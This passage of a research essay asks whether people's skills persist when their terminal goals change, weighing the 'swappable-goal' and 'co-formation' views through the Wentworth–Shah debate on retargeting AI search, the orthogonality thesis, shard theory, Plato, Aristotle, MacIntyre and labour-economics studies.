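# Do skills survive a change of goals? Evidence from conversion, career change and addiction

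## What it would mean for goals and skills to be separable

People sometimes change what they ultimately want. They convert to a religion or leave one, join or leave an extremist movement, shift their loyalty from one state to another, or become addicted to a drug. Goal–skill separability is the degree to which a person's goals can change while their skills stay the same. A physicist who changes sides would remain just as good at physics if separability is high, but would lose some of that ability if it is low. The evidence comes from labour economics, the study of religion, the history of weapons programmes and addiction medicine, and most of it was not designed to answer this question.

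In August 2022 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a way to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend for them. His post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, suggested that engineers who could read a system's internals well enough should find the process that searches for plans and rewire it to aim at a target of their choice. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted in the comments that the systems of most concern would contain such a process. He then asked whether one could easily "retarget the search" in an adult human, given a mechanistic understanding of that person's brain and the power to edit it. Shah expected that one could not. Wentworth expected that one basically could, though the result would be quite unlike a normal human.

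Wentworth explained the proviso by saying that most people usually "operate out of cache" rather than plan afresh, and if pressed are unsure what goal they would plan for. A cached value is a stored judgement of how good an action or situation is, learned under one goal and used without fresh planning. Someone whose planning was fixed on a single goal would pursue it single-mindedly, which few people do. The "yes" itself was based on the variety of jobs that people manage to do on request, while Shah's "no" was based on an expectation that minds stay closely tuned to what they trained on, with search playing a minor role.

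No surgeon can make the edit Shah described. The closest things that happen to real people are conversion, defection and addiction, but they are a rough substitute because they change much else in a person's life along with the goal.

### Goals, skills and tasks

A terminal goal is something a person wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something a person wants because it serves a further goal. The entry *terminal vs instrumental* gives the example of getting into a car, which people do because they want to drive somewhere, not because they enjoy opening car doors. Someone who enjoys chocolate, however, can want to eat it for its own sake. People drop an instrumental goal when they can't reach the end it serves. As Eliezer Yudkowsky observed in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, people don't usually drive to the supermarket if they know the chocolate is gone. A person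 can therefore change plans without changing what they ultimately want.

The distinction between terminal and instrumental goals is less clear in people than in definitions. *Terminal Value*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, says nobody knows how well the concept fits living beings. Richard Ngo goes further in *An analogy that points at one way I think the instrumental/terminal goal…*, arguing that people start with some early values and develop strategies for achieving them. Those strategies become entrenched and lead to further strategies, until no clear line separates ends from means. Ngo would describe a person's goals by which ones have power over which others, and by how easily each can be replaced. For this report, a conversion counts as a change of terminal goal, or close enough to one, if it replaces a goal that governed many others.

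A skill is a learned ability to bring about a kind of result, and we measure it by performance, whatever the effort or intention behind it. A cook who reliably makes good omelettes has that skill whether the motive is wages or affection. Most skills include tacit knowledge, which is know-how that comes from practice and that nobody can fully write down. Polanyi (1962) pointed out in *Tacit Knowing* that people who can ride a bicycle cannot explain how they keep their balance, and may ride happily with an entirely wrong theory of it. Intellectual work also depends on tacit knowledge. A medical student can read the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but Polanyi thought this knowledge useless until the student had learned to apply it at the bedside. Because tacit knowledge cannot be fully written down, a person who loses it cannot simply look it up again.

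Retargetable search is a planning process that can take many different goals as input and return a plan for any of them. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, published five days after the first post, Wentworth gave the example of planning a trip to the grocery shop. The planner's calendar is full, so they look for a free slot first. There are plenty of shops, so they can leave that choice until later and pick one near the day's other business. Then they remember that frozen food has to go straight home, and move the trip to the end of the day. Finding a free slot first would help a busy person just as much with a workout or a visit to the cinema. Wentworth added that problem-solving also involves gathering information, modelling the situation and carrying out the plan. So a person's search could accept a new goal easily even if their physical skills, perception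 or knowledge were wrong for it. The 2022 disagreement was about planning, which is only part of the question of whether skills in general are separable from goals.

Task distance is how much the work a person now does differs from the work they trained on, whatever their goals. A carpenter who becomes a cabinet maker has moved a short way, and one who becomes a baker has moved much further. The example comes from Gathmann and Schönberg's *How General is Human Capital?* (2008), which gives the idea a numerical form. In its simplest model, every occupation mixes analytical and manual tasks, with a weight *w* between 0 and 1 on the analytical ones. The distance between two occupations is |*w*₁ − *w*₂|, and the model assumes that a worker who moves can transfer a share of skill equal to 1 − |*w*₁ − *w*₂|. Someone who goes from an occupation with a weight of 0.75 to one with a weight of 0.5 keeps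 75 percent. The formula does not include the worker's goals. For real occupations, Gathmann and Schönberg built a distance measure from surveys of 30,000 German employees about the tasks they performed. Bakers and cooks were very close together, while the longest move in the data was from banker to unskilled construction worker.

### What each side expects

On the swappable-goal view, a new goal can replace an old one, and the person's existing skills can serve the new goal immediately. Proponents expect someone with a new terminal goal to perform any familiar task as well as before, as long as they still have a reason to do it well, and expect the change to show in which tasks they choose.

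On the co-formation view, the same learning shaped a person's values and skills, so changing one changes the other. People who hold this view expect a change of goals to cause some loss of skill, even on familiar work, and expect recovery to take practice. *The pointer resolution problem*, a response to Wentworth's proposal, describes the mechanism for machines: shortcuts specialised to a target make search much more efficient, and whoever changes the target has to learn new ones.

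If values and skills form together, long training in a new skill should also change what the trainee wants, but the swappable-goal view gives no reason to expect that. A position between the two is that some skills are more separable from goals than others.

### What a fair test needs

Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, counted two mental processes as separate modules if each can be changed without changing the other. Showing this takes two factors, one that changes only the first process and one that changes only the second. For goals and skills, the first factor would be something like a conversion, and the second something like a course of training. A convert who keeps every skill is therefore only half of the evidence needed. The other half is a trainee who gains a skill and keeps the same goals.

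Sternberg also distinguished pure measures, which reflect a single process, from composite measures, which reflect several. Performance at work is composite because it depends on effort, equipment and other people as well as skill. Perhaps the most famous attempt at pure measures is signal detection theory. For example, a customs officer told to catch every smuggler will open more suitcases than one told to keep the queue moving. An analyst can use the officer's hits and false alarms to calculate one figure for how well the officer tells smugglers from tourists and another for how readily the officer opens a case. New orders should change only the second figure. Sternberg cautioned that the purity of such measures is also a hypothesis, and usually needs a separate test.

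Outside the laboratory, establishing that a person's terminal goal changed at all is the hardest part. The AI Alignment Forum entry notes that people cannot fully introspect their terminal values, which often contradict one another, so a declaration of faith or loyalty is weak evidence. People also change sides for money or out of fear while wanting what they wanted before. Giving up income or family for the new cause, and persisting when nobody is looking, is better evidence. Even then, the change may be partial. In *Why Motivated Reasoning?* (2026), Wentworth guessed that a human head contains two evaluators of plans, a short-sighted one that runs on feeling and a longer-range one that evolved more recently. In his account, the first tries to trick the second, as when someone who ought to go to bed at ten finds persuasive reasons to play another turn of a computer game. If he is right,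 a conversion might redirect the longer-range evaluator and leave the other unchanged, and Shah's question about "the" search would have two answers.

An investigator has to measure skill both before and after the change of goals. If converts perform worse than their former colleagues, only the earlier measurement can show whether they lost ability or never had as much. The measurements have to be of results, because reports that a convert "lost interest" or "worked day and night" describe effort rather than skill. The task should be the same both times. If it differs, the investigator has to measure how much and allow for the drop in performance that the difference alone would cause.

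A change of goal often separates people from their colleagues, and that loss alone can badly hurt their performance. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, followed star security analysts who changed employers. Their performance fell immediately and stayed down for at least five years. The drop was largest for those who moved alone or joined a less capable firm, while analysts who brought team members showed no significant decline. The analysts presumably kept the same basic goals when they changed employers. Someone who defects alone also loses colleagues, and a careless observer would attribute the resulting drop in performance to the new allegiance.

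The workplace affects performance even when nobody leaves a job. In *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, Huckman and Pisano studied cardiac surgeons who operated at several hospitals in the same year, using patient deaths to measure performance. A surgeon's results at one hospital improved with the number of operations the surgeon did there, but not significantly with the number done elsewhere. Some of the surgeons' performance was therefore specific to the hospital, even though their goals and line of work stayed the same.

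Drugs are another cause of poor performance, and the main one to exclude in cases of addiction. A drug that slows reactions or makes the hands unsteady lowers performance while it is in the body, whether or not the person's goals have changed. Lower effort is harder to exclude because a new goal often makes old work seem pointless, and people who have stopped caring about a job do it worse even though they still know how. One way to test for this is to offer a reward the person would want under either goal and see whether the old performance returns.

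### Four kinds of case

Two of these conditions, a change of goal and a change of task, can each occur without the other, so there are four kinds of case.

| | Task unchanged | Task changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Terminal goal changed** | An engineer builds the same kind of weapon for a new state | A virologist who has joined a sect works with bacteria |
| **Terminal goal unchanged** | A worker stays in the same job with the same aims | A worker changes occupation for better pay |

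The top row has real examples. Weapons engineers have gone to work for former enemies, and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that tried to make biological weapons, had a virologist among its members. The engineer's place in the table is disputable, because someone who wanted above all to build rockets may keep that goal whichever country they work for. The worker is at the bottom right because Gathmann and Schönberg assume that people look for the occupation with the highest earnings, so their goal stays the same when their tasks change.

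No single cell can settle the question. If the virologist fails with bacteria, someone who holds the co-formation view can blame the new faith, while someone who holds the swappable-goal view can blame the change of subject. Both would expect a worker who changes occupation to lose some skill, so that loss wouldn't favor either view. An engineer's success under the new state doesn't by itself show that goals are swappable, because the whole field may have advanced in those years, which could mask a real loss of skill. We can only tell how much progress to subtract by looking at engineers who stayed where they were.

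Suppose, using invented scores, that all four people score 100 at the start and that the two changes of task are equally large. A year later, the worker who changes nothing still scores 100, and the worker who changes occupation scores 80 because the task is new. If goals are swappable, the engineer should score 100 and the virologist 80. If values and skills formed together, both should score lower, say 85 and 65. The evidence on the two views is therefore the difference between the two rows within each column, since the difference between columns reflects only the change of task.

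The gap might also be small in the left-hand column and large in the right, with the engineer at 100 and the virologist at 50. In that case, the change of goal would have left old skills intact but impaired the learning of new ones.

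## The view that goals can be swapped while skills stay

People who hold the swappable-goal view think a skill can serve any purpose its owner has. For example, a locksmith can use the same knowledge to fit a lock or to open one without the key. The idea is far older than the 2022 exchange. Plato used it to challenge other people's definitions of justice.

### Skills that work both ways

In Book I of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates' argument against Polemarchus depends on both men taking for granted that a skill can serve opposite goals. Polemarchus has defined justice as helping friends and harming enemies. He agrees that the boxer who is best at landing blows is also best at guarding against them, that whoever knows how to ward off a disease also knows how to spread it unnoticed, and that a good guardian of an army is good at stealing a march on the enemy. It follows that a skilful guardian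 of anything is also a skilful thief of it, so if the just man is an expert at guarding money, he must also be an expert at stealing it. Polemarchus admits that he no longer knows what he meant.

However, these examples change the task as well as the aim. A night watchman who became a thief could still use his knowledge of a fence's weak points, but he might be too slow to climb it.

In Plato's *Hippias Minor*, Socrates asks Hippias, a teacher who boasts of his arithmetic, about three times seven hundred. Hippias could give the right answer faster than anyone, or a wrong answer every time if he preferred to lie. Someone ignorant of arithmetic who tried to lie might give the right answer, 2,100, by accident. Socrates argues that a runner who chooses to run slowly, an archer who misses deliberately and a doctor who harms patients on purpose are each better at their art than someone who fails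 without meaning to. On this account, skill is control over the result and doesn't depend on which result the person wants.

Socrates then treats justice as a skill too, and concludes that only a good man does wrong on purpose. Hippias can't accept this, and Socrates says he can't either. In *Does the Good Man Do Injustice Voluntarily?*, Stefou argues that the just man refuses to do injustice because he does not want to. If so, a just man and a skilled crook could have the same abilities and differ only in their desires.

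In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle tried to explain why some capacities can produce opposite effects. Medicine, for example, can produce health or disease, whereas heat can only heat. He reasoned that a single account explains both a thing and its absence, so a doctor who understands what keeps a body healthy also understands what would happen without it. If such a capacity acted automatically, as fire does, it would produce opposite effects at the same time, which is impossible. Aristotle concluded that something else, "desire or will", must decide between them, and so he in effect separated the goal from the skill.

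He also made a qualification that supports the opposing view. He thought medical knowledge concerns health by its own nature and disease only "in a sense, accidentally". A doctor who became a poisoner would have learned directly how to heal but would have to work out how to harm, and might for a while be worse at harming than at healing.

Augustine applied the idea to people who had actually changed their ultimate goals. He had taught rhetoric in secular schools, and in Book IV of *On Christian Doctrine* (426) he argued that eloquence is "available for both sides". He asked why good men don't study it for the sake of truth, if bad men use it to win worthless causes. Book II had already blamed the misuse of eloquence on the people who misuse it, not on eloquence itself. Augustine wrote that converts such as Cyprian and Lactantius came out of Egypt loaded with gold and silver, by which he meant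 the pagan learning they brought to the Church. But he was defending the use of that learning, and he did not compare how well these men spoke or wrote before and after they converted.

### The orthogonality thesis

Aristotle expected a fully rational person to choose good ends as well as effective means. *Instrumental Rationality and the Human Dimensions* traces the narrower modern idea, that reason only finds the best means to an end, to the age of Hobbes and Hume. The social scientist Herbert Simon held a version of this idea. Spender (2024), in *Simon and Knight*, quotes him as writing that reasoning can begin only once there is a set of "should's", the values to achieve, and a set of "is's", the facts about the world.

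Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) extended this to all possible minds with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final (terminal) goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and his main argument is that a search for good plans can serve any goal. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never minds what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. The man might book an agonising operation for a Tuesday to avoid a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but Bostrom argues that the man could still be excellent at planning.

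Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind might lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might soon make itself so if it could alter itself.

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents with almost any final goal can exist. One of his arguments comes close to discussing conversion. Any very intelligent agent has to predict the consequences of its actions. Armstrong argues that anyone who thinks only certain goals are compatible with high intelligence must believe that an agent with those goals would automatically lose its general ability to predict well if its goals changed. He finds this hard to believe, and I agree when the claim is about prediction in general. It is easier to believe that a person would lose some ability in areas where they had relied on shortcuts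 suited to the old goal.

Bostrom and Armstrong were writing about which minds are possible, not about how human minds are built. If they are right, a brilliant chemist who cares only about counting grains of sand could exist. It doesn't follow that an actual chemist who came to care only about sand would still be brilliant at chemistry the next morning. Bostrom himself describes human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds, and notes that a combination can be logically possible without being easy to produce. A conversion changes one agent's goals over time, and Armstrong expressly declines to argue that goals and intelligence can vary freely in that way.

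Armstrong observes that scientists of great ability have held very different values, from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton. This shows that similar ability can develop alongside different values, but not that Darwin could have taken on Newton's values in middle age without losing any ability. Armstrong also points out that someone with a gun to their head will do almost anything, even though the gun has not changed their intelligence or ability. Employees, too, write emotional press releases that they don't agree with at all. But in both cases, only the person's instrumental goals change. Their terminal goal, to live or to earn money, stays the same.

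### The planner as a formula

Decision theorists have a standard way to write down an agent that plans perfectly:

chosen action = the *a* that makes Σ *P*(*s* | *a*) × *U*(*s*) as large as possible

Here *a* is an action the agent could take and *s* is a possible outcome. *P*(*s* | *a*) is the world model, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent takes that action. *U*(*s*) is the goal, written as a score for how much the agent wants each outcome. For each action, the agent multiplies every outcome's probability by its score and adds up the results. The total is the action's expected value, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected value.

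Aristotle's doctor is a simple example, here with invented numbers. Drug A cures 90 percent of patients and harms the other 10 percent, while drug B cures 20 percent and harms 80 percent. A doctor who wants to heal gives a cure a score of 1 and harm a score of 0, so drug A has an expected value of 0.9 and drug B has 0.2. A doctor who wants to harm reverses the scores, which gives drug A an expected value of 0.1 and drug B 0.8, and so chooses B. Only *U* has changed, since the doctor still has the same drugs, knows the same facts about them and does the same arithmetic.

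Armstrong notes that the orthogonality thesis would be trivially true for an agent built like this, because anyone could replace one *U* with another. He lists humans among the agents that are not built this way. He does imagine surgery that replaces a charity worker's goal of "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips in the universe", but calls this "more speculative". The worker is devoted to saving lives in poor countries but never meets the people saved. This makes the example a favourable case for the view, because the worker's goal is already to increase an abstract quantity from a distance. A nurse's skill at calming patients would be harder to redirect towards making paperclips.

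The formula also covers only planning, and it takes the world model, *P*, as given. A doctor who spent twenty years learning which doses heal may have only a rough idea of which doses kill. *P* would then be inaccurate in the area that matters for the new goal.

### Wentworth's case for human beings

Wentworth's argument matters here because it is about people, and because he tries to explain how a mind without a neat *U* could still accept a new goal. *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* opens with an example of everyday competence, the tasks that one man, Benito, had to do in his job over a couple of years. He resolved neighbours' complaints at a party, found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, set moderation policies for a website and shipped books abroad by Christmas. He did most of these only once, and Wentworth, who used his services, thought he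 did them decently.

This evidence comes from one capable man, judged by a satisfied user of his work. Still, almost everyone knows somebody like him, and it would be hard to explain how he managed if each new aim required a new set of planning skills. The example has the same weakness as Armstrong's. Benito presumably wanted the same things from life throughout, and his employer changed only his next task.

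Wentworth tries to bridge that gap with recursion, in which a process solves a problem by calling on itself to solve parts of it. Someone planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle looks for a way to San Francisco or Sacramento, then a way on from there, rather than comparing complete routes. Each stage is a smaller search with its own destination, so a planning process that accepted only "Seattle" as a goal would be useless for the stages in between. A good planner must therefore already accept new goals many times an hour, and its terminal goal is the first in the chain. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth wrote that he would change only this "outermost call" and leave the planner free to set its own subgoals.

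Shah granted that a learned program could plausibly have this structure, and said that recursion was the main thing he had not been thinking about. He still expected trouble swapping a human's goals. The argument depends on the assumption that a person's deepest goals enter planning the same way as the goal of getting to Sacramento. If a faith or a loyalty also affects what someone notices and which ideas occur to them, changing the outermost call would not be enough.

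Shah also thought that heuristics, the rules of thumb that keep a search from taking too long, would have to change along with the goal. Wentworth replied that a planner can generate new heuristics by relaxation, which means ignoring most of a problem's constraints, solving the easier problem that remains, and using the answer as a guide to the original.

His example is a maze. If the walls are ignored, the shortest way to the exit is a straight line, whose length is easy to calculate. In the real maze, the planner first explores wherever that straight-line distance is shortest. Suppose the exit is 6 metres east and 8 metres north of the entrance. One passage leads to a point 3 metres east and 4 metres north, which is 5 metres from the exit, and another leads to a point 6 metres due east, which is 8 metres from it. The planner tries the first passage. If someone moves the exit to a point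 9 metres due east of the entrance, the distances become about 7.2 metres and 3 metres, and the planner tries the second. The rule can mislead, since either passage might be a dead end, but it works equally well for both exits, so the planner has nothing to relearn.

Wentworth thinks many human heuristics are specific to an environment but not to a goal, because most goals share the same constraints. Whatever people want, they can only travel so fast and carry so much, they have limited time and money, and they live under the same laws. Someone who converts but stays in the same town would therefore keep most of what they knew about getting things done there.

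But moving the exit of a maze is a small change of goal. Leon Lang, commenting on the post, thought heuristics were independent of goals "at least for similar types of goals", such as reaching one city or another. Wentworth himself says that straight-line distance doesn't help with moderating an online debate, and another commenter objected that a chess engine's shortcuts for winning would be useless for most other aims. If so, how much skill a convert keeps would depend on how similar the new goal is to the old one.

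Wentworth's concession that people mostly act "out of cache" limits his argument further. People store solutions to common problems, such as the quickest way to the station or how to raise money, and these speed up planning for almost any goal. But people also rely on cached values. A doctor, for example, may remember that drug A scored 0.9 and no longer recalculate the score. If *U* changes, the remembered score is out of date, and the doctor will go on prescribing drug A from habit, despite still being able to work out the right answer. If most expert work relies on such memories, a new convert could perform badly for some time even if Wentworth is right about the planner.

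### What would count against the view

The simplest prediction of this view is that converts do familiar work as well as before. If a surgeon converted, kept operating with the same team and still cared about the results, but lost more patients, that would be evidence against the prediction. The evidence would be stronger if many converts got worse at their work while colleagues who had kept their goals did not.

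The view also implies that motives are interchangeable. Given equal training and effort, people who serve a cause for pay or out of fear should get the same results as people who believe in it. The view would be hard to defend if believers consistently did better at the same task and no reward could close the gap.

If Plato and Aristotle are right, experts who turn against their old aims should be unusually good at defeating them. A doctor should make a better poisoner than a layperson with the same access to drugs, and a former guard should make a better thief than someone who has only studied the building's plans. If the experts did no better than these non-experts, that would count against the idea that the same knowledge serves both ends.

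Wentworth's account of heuristics also predicts that a convert who stays at home should lose little skill, while one who moves to a country with different laws and customs should lose more, about as much as an emigrant who never converted. If the convert who stayed lost as much as the one who moved, the heuristics must have depended on the goal.

The cache of stored judgements is the hardest part of the view to test, because anyone could blame a convert's poor performance on outdated judgements that the convert has yet to revise. But someone with outdated judgements should improve as soon as they slow down and think the problem through, whereas someone who has lost an ability will need practice. If converts had plenty of time to think, still did badly at work they used to do well, and improved only as fast as beginners, the swappable-goal view would be wrong about them.

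## The view that values and skills are formed together

People who hold the co-formation view expect someone who adopts a new terminal goal to lose some ability, because they learned it while pursuing the old one. They give four arguments, each with a different weak point, based on the drawbacks of flexibility, how people learn, how people see a situation, and what it takes to be good at a practice.

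### The price of flexibility

The planner in the last section could exchange one goal for another because it calculated the value of every action afresh. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that a mind that could serve any goal equally well would need a lot of computation and memory, because it would have to plan each decision from scratch and remember facts that don't matter now but might matter under some other goal. A mind that will only serve one goal, or a few similar ones, does better to specialise.

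In Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge distinguishes making a new plan from relying on stored solutions, which take a lot of computation to learn but little to use afterwards. Research in cognitive science suggests that people do both. They rely almost entirely on stored solutions when a task is familiar, or when they are distracted or juggling several tasks, and they can plan when a task is new and they have the energy. Experts working quickly should therefore depend heavily on stored solutions.

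Cached values are among the simplest of these. A learner tries an action, sees how good the result is, and moves the stored value part of the way towards it:

new value = old value + *α* × (result − old value)

Here *α* is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. A fuller version of the rule, called Q-learning, also counts the value of the best action available next.

The rule shows how long the doctor from the last section, who now wants to cause harm, would keep prescribing drug A from habit. The stored values are still 0.9 for drug A and 0.2 for drug B, although the true values are now 0.1 and 0.8. With *α* at 0.1 and average results, the stored value of drug A falls to 0.82 after one patient and about 0.75 after two. Unless the doctor stops to think, drug B starts to look better only after 20 patients, when the stored value of drug A falls below 0.2.

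Millidge describes a deeper kind of specialisation that thinking could not undo. A learner trained towards a single goal may never take in facts irrelevant to it. A postman who has walked the same streets for thirty years may know every letterbox and have no idea which roofs need repair. If he came to care about roofs, he would have to walk the streets again to inspect them.

One commenter in the 2022 thread made a similar objection to Wentworth using Stockfish, a chess program. Stockfish searches through possible moves, and that search could serve another goal. But much of the program's strength comes from a tuned evaluation of which positions are winning, and from endgame tables, which list the result of perfect play once only a few pieces are left. If its goal were instead to have as many pawns as possible, that evaluation would no longer guide the search, and someone might have to recompute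 the tables from scratch. The commenter thought that finding equally good shortcuts for the new goal would probably take a separate learning process.

The example is odd if taken literally, because a player starts with eight pawns and can never gain another. It works better if the new goal is to keep as many pawns as possible until the end of the game.

The commenter also expected the benefits of shortcuts to multiply rather than add. If three shortcuts each make a search ten times faster, a planner that loses all three is a thousand times slower. The commenter thought people are uneven in the same way, since they can build large cubes of iron if they want to but are much better at seeking status.

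Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal, and this also applies to chess. Someone trying to save pawns still needs to know how the pieces move, which squares the opponent attacks, and how to spot a threat three moves ahead. A grandmaster given this goal would probably beat a beginner on the first day, but might lose to someone who had practised saving pawns for years.

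The efficiency argument is weakest on the question of how specialised people are. Stockfish has one goal, whereas a person has to earn a living, make friends and raise children, often using the same abilities. Millidge describes a trade-off with complete flexibility at one end, and places humans somewhere between the extremes. That gives us reason to expect people to lose some skill when their goals change, but we can't infer from it whether a convert would lose 2 percent of their skill or half of it.

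### Learning what to want and how to get it

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, two AI alignment researchers, proposed shard theory in 2022 to explain where human values come from. They think that people are born with crude reward circuitry, such as a liking for sugar, and that experience builds everything else on top of it. A "shard" is an influence on decisions that past rewards created and that particular situations activate.

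Their main example is a baby who drinks some juice. The sweetness sets off a reward, and the brain strengthens whatever thoughts and movements came just before it, such as grabbing the pouch in front of the baby. The next time the baby sees a pouch, it is more likely to grab it. Later the pouch is out of reach, the baby crawls to it, and the reward strengthens crawling towards juice. Later still the pouch is out of sight, so the baby does better if it can work out where the juice might be. By now the baby has a juice shard. When the baby is planning, the shard favours the kinds of plans that led to juice before, and may bring memories of juice to mind at useful moments.

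In this story, the same rewards made the baby care about juice and taught it to fetch juice. The baby did not first acquire the goal and then look for a way to reach it. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner worked, gives a social example. A person tells a joke, a friend smiles, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke. Over time, this inclines the person towards friendship and builds some of the habits that keep friends.

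If adults are like this, Shah was right to expect that retargeting one would be difficult. Their values would be spread across thousands of learned responses, so a surgeon would have no single place to write in a new goal. A convert might sincerely adopt a new faith and still have all the old shards, which could become active again in the old surroundings.

Critics of shard theory doubt that people get most of their values through reward. Children also learn by imitating others from infancy, and they learn a great deal from what people tell them. A teenager can take up a cause after hearing one speech, before practising anything that would serve it. People can also overrule a trained response to follow a conscious plan, as when someone on a diet turns down a glass of juice, and critics think shard theory doesn't adequately explain this kind of control.

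Another objection comes from behaviour genetics. Heritability is the share of the differences between people that genetic differences account for, from 0 to 1. A 2015 analysis that pooled studies of more than 14 million pairs of twins put average heritability across human traits at 0.49, and the figure for political values is about 0.4. Researchers have found some heritability for religiosity and for leaving a religion. Critics think these findings are hard to reconcile with a theory in which nearly all values develop from a few crude rewards. Defenders reply that mathematical ability is heritable too, although nobody is born knowing algebra. Genes could affect how a brain learns, or what it finds rewarding, without specifying the values that result.

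That reply seems enough to save the theory, but the theory is also hard to test. One of its proponents accepted that it rules out few values or actions, because the right history of rewards could produce almost any of them, and suggested testing its assumptions about the brain instead.

Even if shard theory is true, it may not support the co-formation view, because two things can have the same origin and still be separable afterwards. The rewards that taught someone to tell jokes may also have taught them to love their friends, but a professional comedian can tell the same jokes to strangers for money. To infer from shard theory that a change of values would cause a loss of skill, we would have to show that the skill still depends on the value.

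### Seeing the options

Before people can make a choice, they have to divide the situation into options. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz argues that in humans this division is itself part of valuing. The set of situations and actions that a person distinguishes when making a decision is called a state space.

Aronowitz imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer believes she should keep meat and dairy apart, and her feelings match her beliefs. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. Someone who asked "spicy or not?" might choose a different meal from the same fridge. Aronowitz thinks Masha is ambivalent, because her old values survive in the questions she asks. On the usual account, she has secular values and some leftover habits of thought.

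Another of Aronowitz's characters, Hamza, cares about birds and is buying windows. He sorts the windows into single-pane and double-pane, and chooses double because single panes are on average slightly worse for birds. The coating on the glass matters far more, because birds are much safer with coatings they can see. Hamza knows this but doesn't sort the windows by coating, so he chooses badly by his own standards. His goal, knowledge and reasoning are all sound, but he still fails because he divided up the options in the wrong way.

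Some psychologists measure how good a state space is by subtracting the mental effort of using it from the value of the best plan it allows. The best state space therefore depends on the goal. Aronowitz gives the example of three robots in a hedge maze. A robot that has to find the way out needs little more than a floor plan. One that trims the hedges needs to know their height and length, and one that clears the paths needs to know where the obstacles are and how heavy they are. If an engineer gave the first robot the goal of trimming hedges, it would do the job badly however well it planned, because its floor plan would not include the hedges' heights.

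Aronowitz accepts that the values of a robot like this lie only in its goal, because the designer chose the goal first and worked out the state space from it. People also get their state spaces from other sources, such as language, custom and their own past. Aronowitz cites an experiment by Gerwien and von Stutterheim (2018), who asked French and German speakers to watch videos and press a key whenever a new event began. French speakers, whose language tends to use a new verb when a moving person changes direction, were more likely to press the key at a turn. Rebuilding a state space after every change of values would also take a lot of work, because a person would have to translate everything they knew into the new one.

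The co-formation view can plausibly explain how a convert could lose skill at a familiar task. Suppose a forester who has spent twenty years growing timber comes to care only about wildlife. In the same wood, the forester still sees straight trunks and crooked ones, and may walk past a rotting log full of beetles. The forester can identify every tree as well as before, but is worse at managing the wood for wildlife than someone who learned to do that.

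The evidence for the crucial step is thin. Masha is imaginary, and Aronowitz could find no study of whether people's past values survive in the way they divide up the world. The French and German speakers differed in language, not in values. Some divisions may also be very easy to change. A shop assistant could correct Hamza by asking which coating he wanted. Others, such as those a radiologist uses to spot a tumour, take years to learn. The argument matters much more if the divisions experts rely on are like these.

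Masha's case also supports the swappable-goal view to some extent. Her beliefs and feelings changed while her way of planning meals stayed the same, so the two look separable. Aronowitz avoids this conclusion by counting the old divisions as values, which means that Masha's values have not completely changed. Whether or not that is the right use of the word, the change of goals left one of her abilities intact, and she can presumably cook as well as ever.

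### Being good at a practice

Aristotle's remarks about medicine in the last section treated skill as something that desire directs. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he makes an exception for practical wisdom, the ability to judge well what to do in life as a whole. Practical wisdom requires cleverness, which is the power to find the steps that lead to any target, good or bad. A swindler can be as clever as an honest lawyer, but Aristotle thinks that nobody can have practical wisdom without also being good, because vice distorts a person's view of what is worth aiming at.

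Aristotle has an answer to the puzzle in Plato's *Hippias Minor*, where Socrates seemed to prove that only a good man does wrong on purpose. He says that in a craft, someone who makes a mistake deliberately is better than someone who can't help it, but that in practical wisdom the reverse is true. He also says that pleasure and pain can corrupt a person's judgement about how to act, but not about whether the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. On this view, a good geometer who became a bad person would still be good at geometry.

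Aristotle's claim may be true only by definition. A respected judge might turn to crime and remain just as shrewd about people, evidence and risk. Aristotle would say that the judge had lost practical wisdom and kept only cleverness. But if the judge can still do everything as well as before, only the name of the ability has changed. Evidence for the co-formation view would have to show a measurable loss of ability.

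In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a child who doesn't want to learn. He offers the child 50 cents' worth of candy to play once a week and another 50 cents' worth for winning. The child plays to win, but has every reason to cheat if nobody will notice. MacIntyre hopes that the analysis, imagination and competition particular to chess will eventually give the child new reasons to play. Cheating would then deprive the child of what they had come to want.

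MacIntyre calls rewards such as candy, money and status external goods because people can get them in many other ways. Internal goods belong to a particular practice, and *Missing the point?* (2026) explains that people can achieve them only by taking part in that practice according to its standards. For a portrait painter, they include excellent portraits and the life of a painter. People need some skill even to recognise internal goods, so the child learns what to want from chess by learning to play it.

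Agnes Callard develops a similar idea in *Aspiration* (2018). Someone might take a music appreciation class because they want to love classical music, although they can't yet hear what there is to love. They can't act on the full reason for listening, because only someone who already valued the music could grasp that reason. Callard argues that they act on a provisional reason, which they expect to replace with a better one, and that they come to value the music by learning to listen to it.

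MacIntyre and Callard make a good case that training can change what people want, which is half of what the co-formation view needs. They give less support to the other half, that values and skills depend on each other. A chess player who came to care only about prize money would have a reason to cheat but would not forget how to play, and might play as well as ever with an arbiter watching. Many people are good at jobs they have never learned to love. Values can also outlast skills, since a violinist with arthritis may love music as much as before.

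### Where skill should fall and old values should remain

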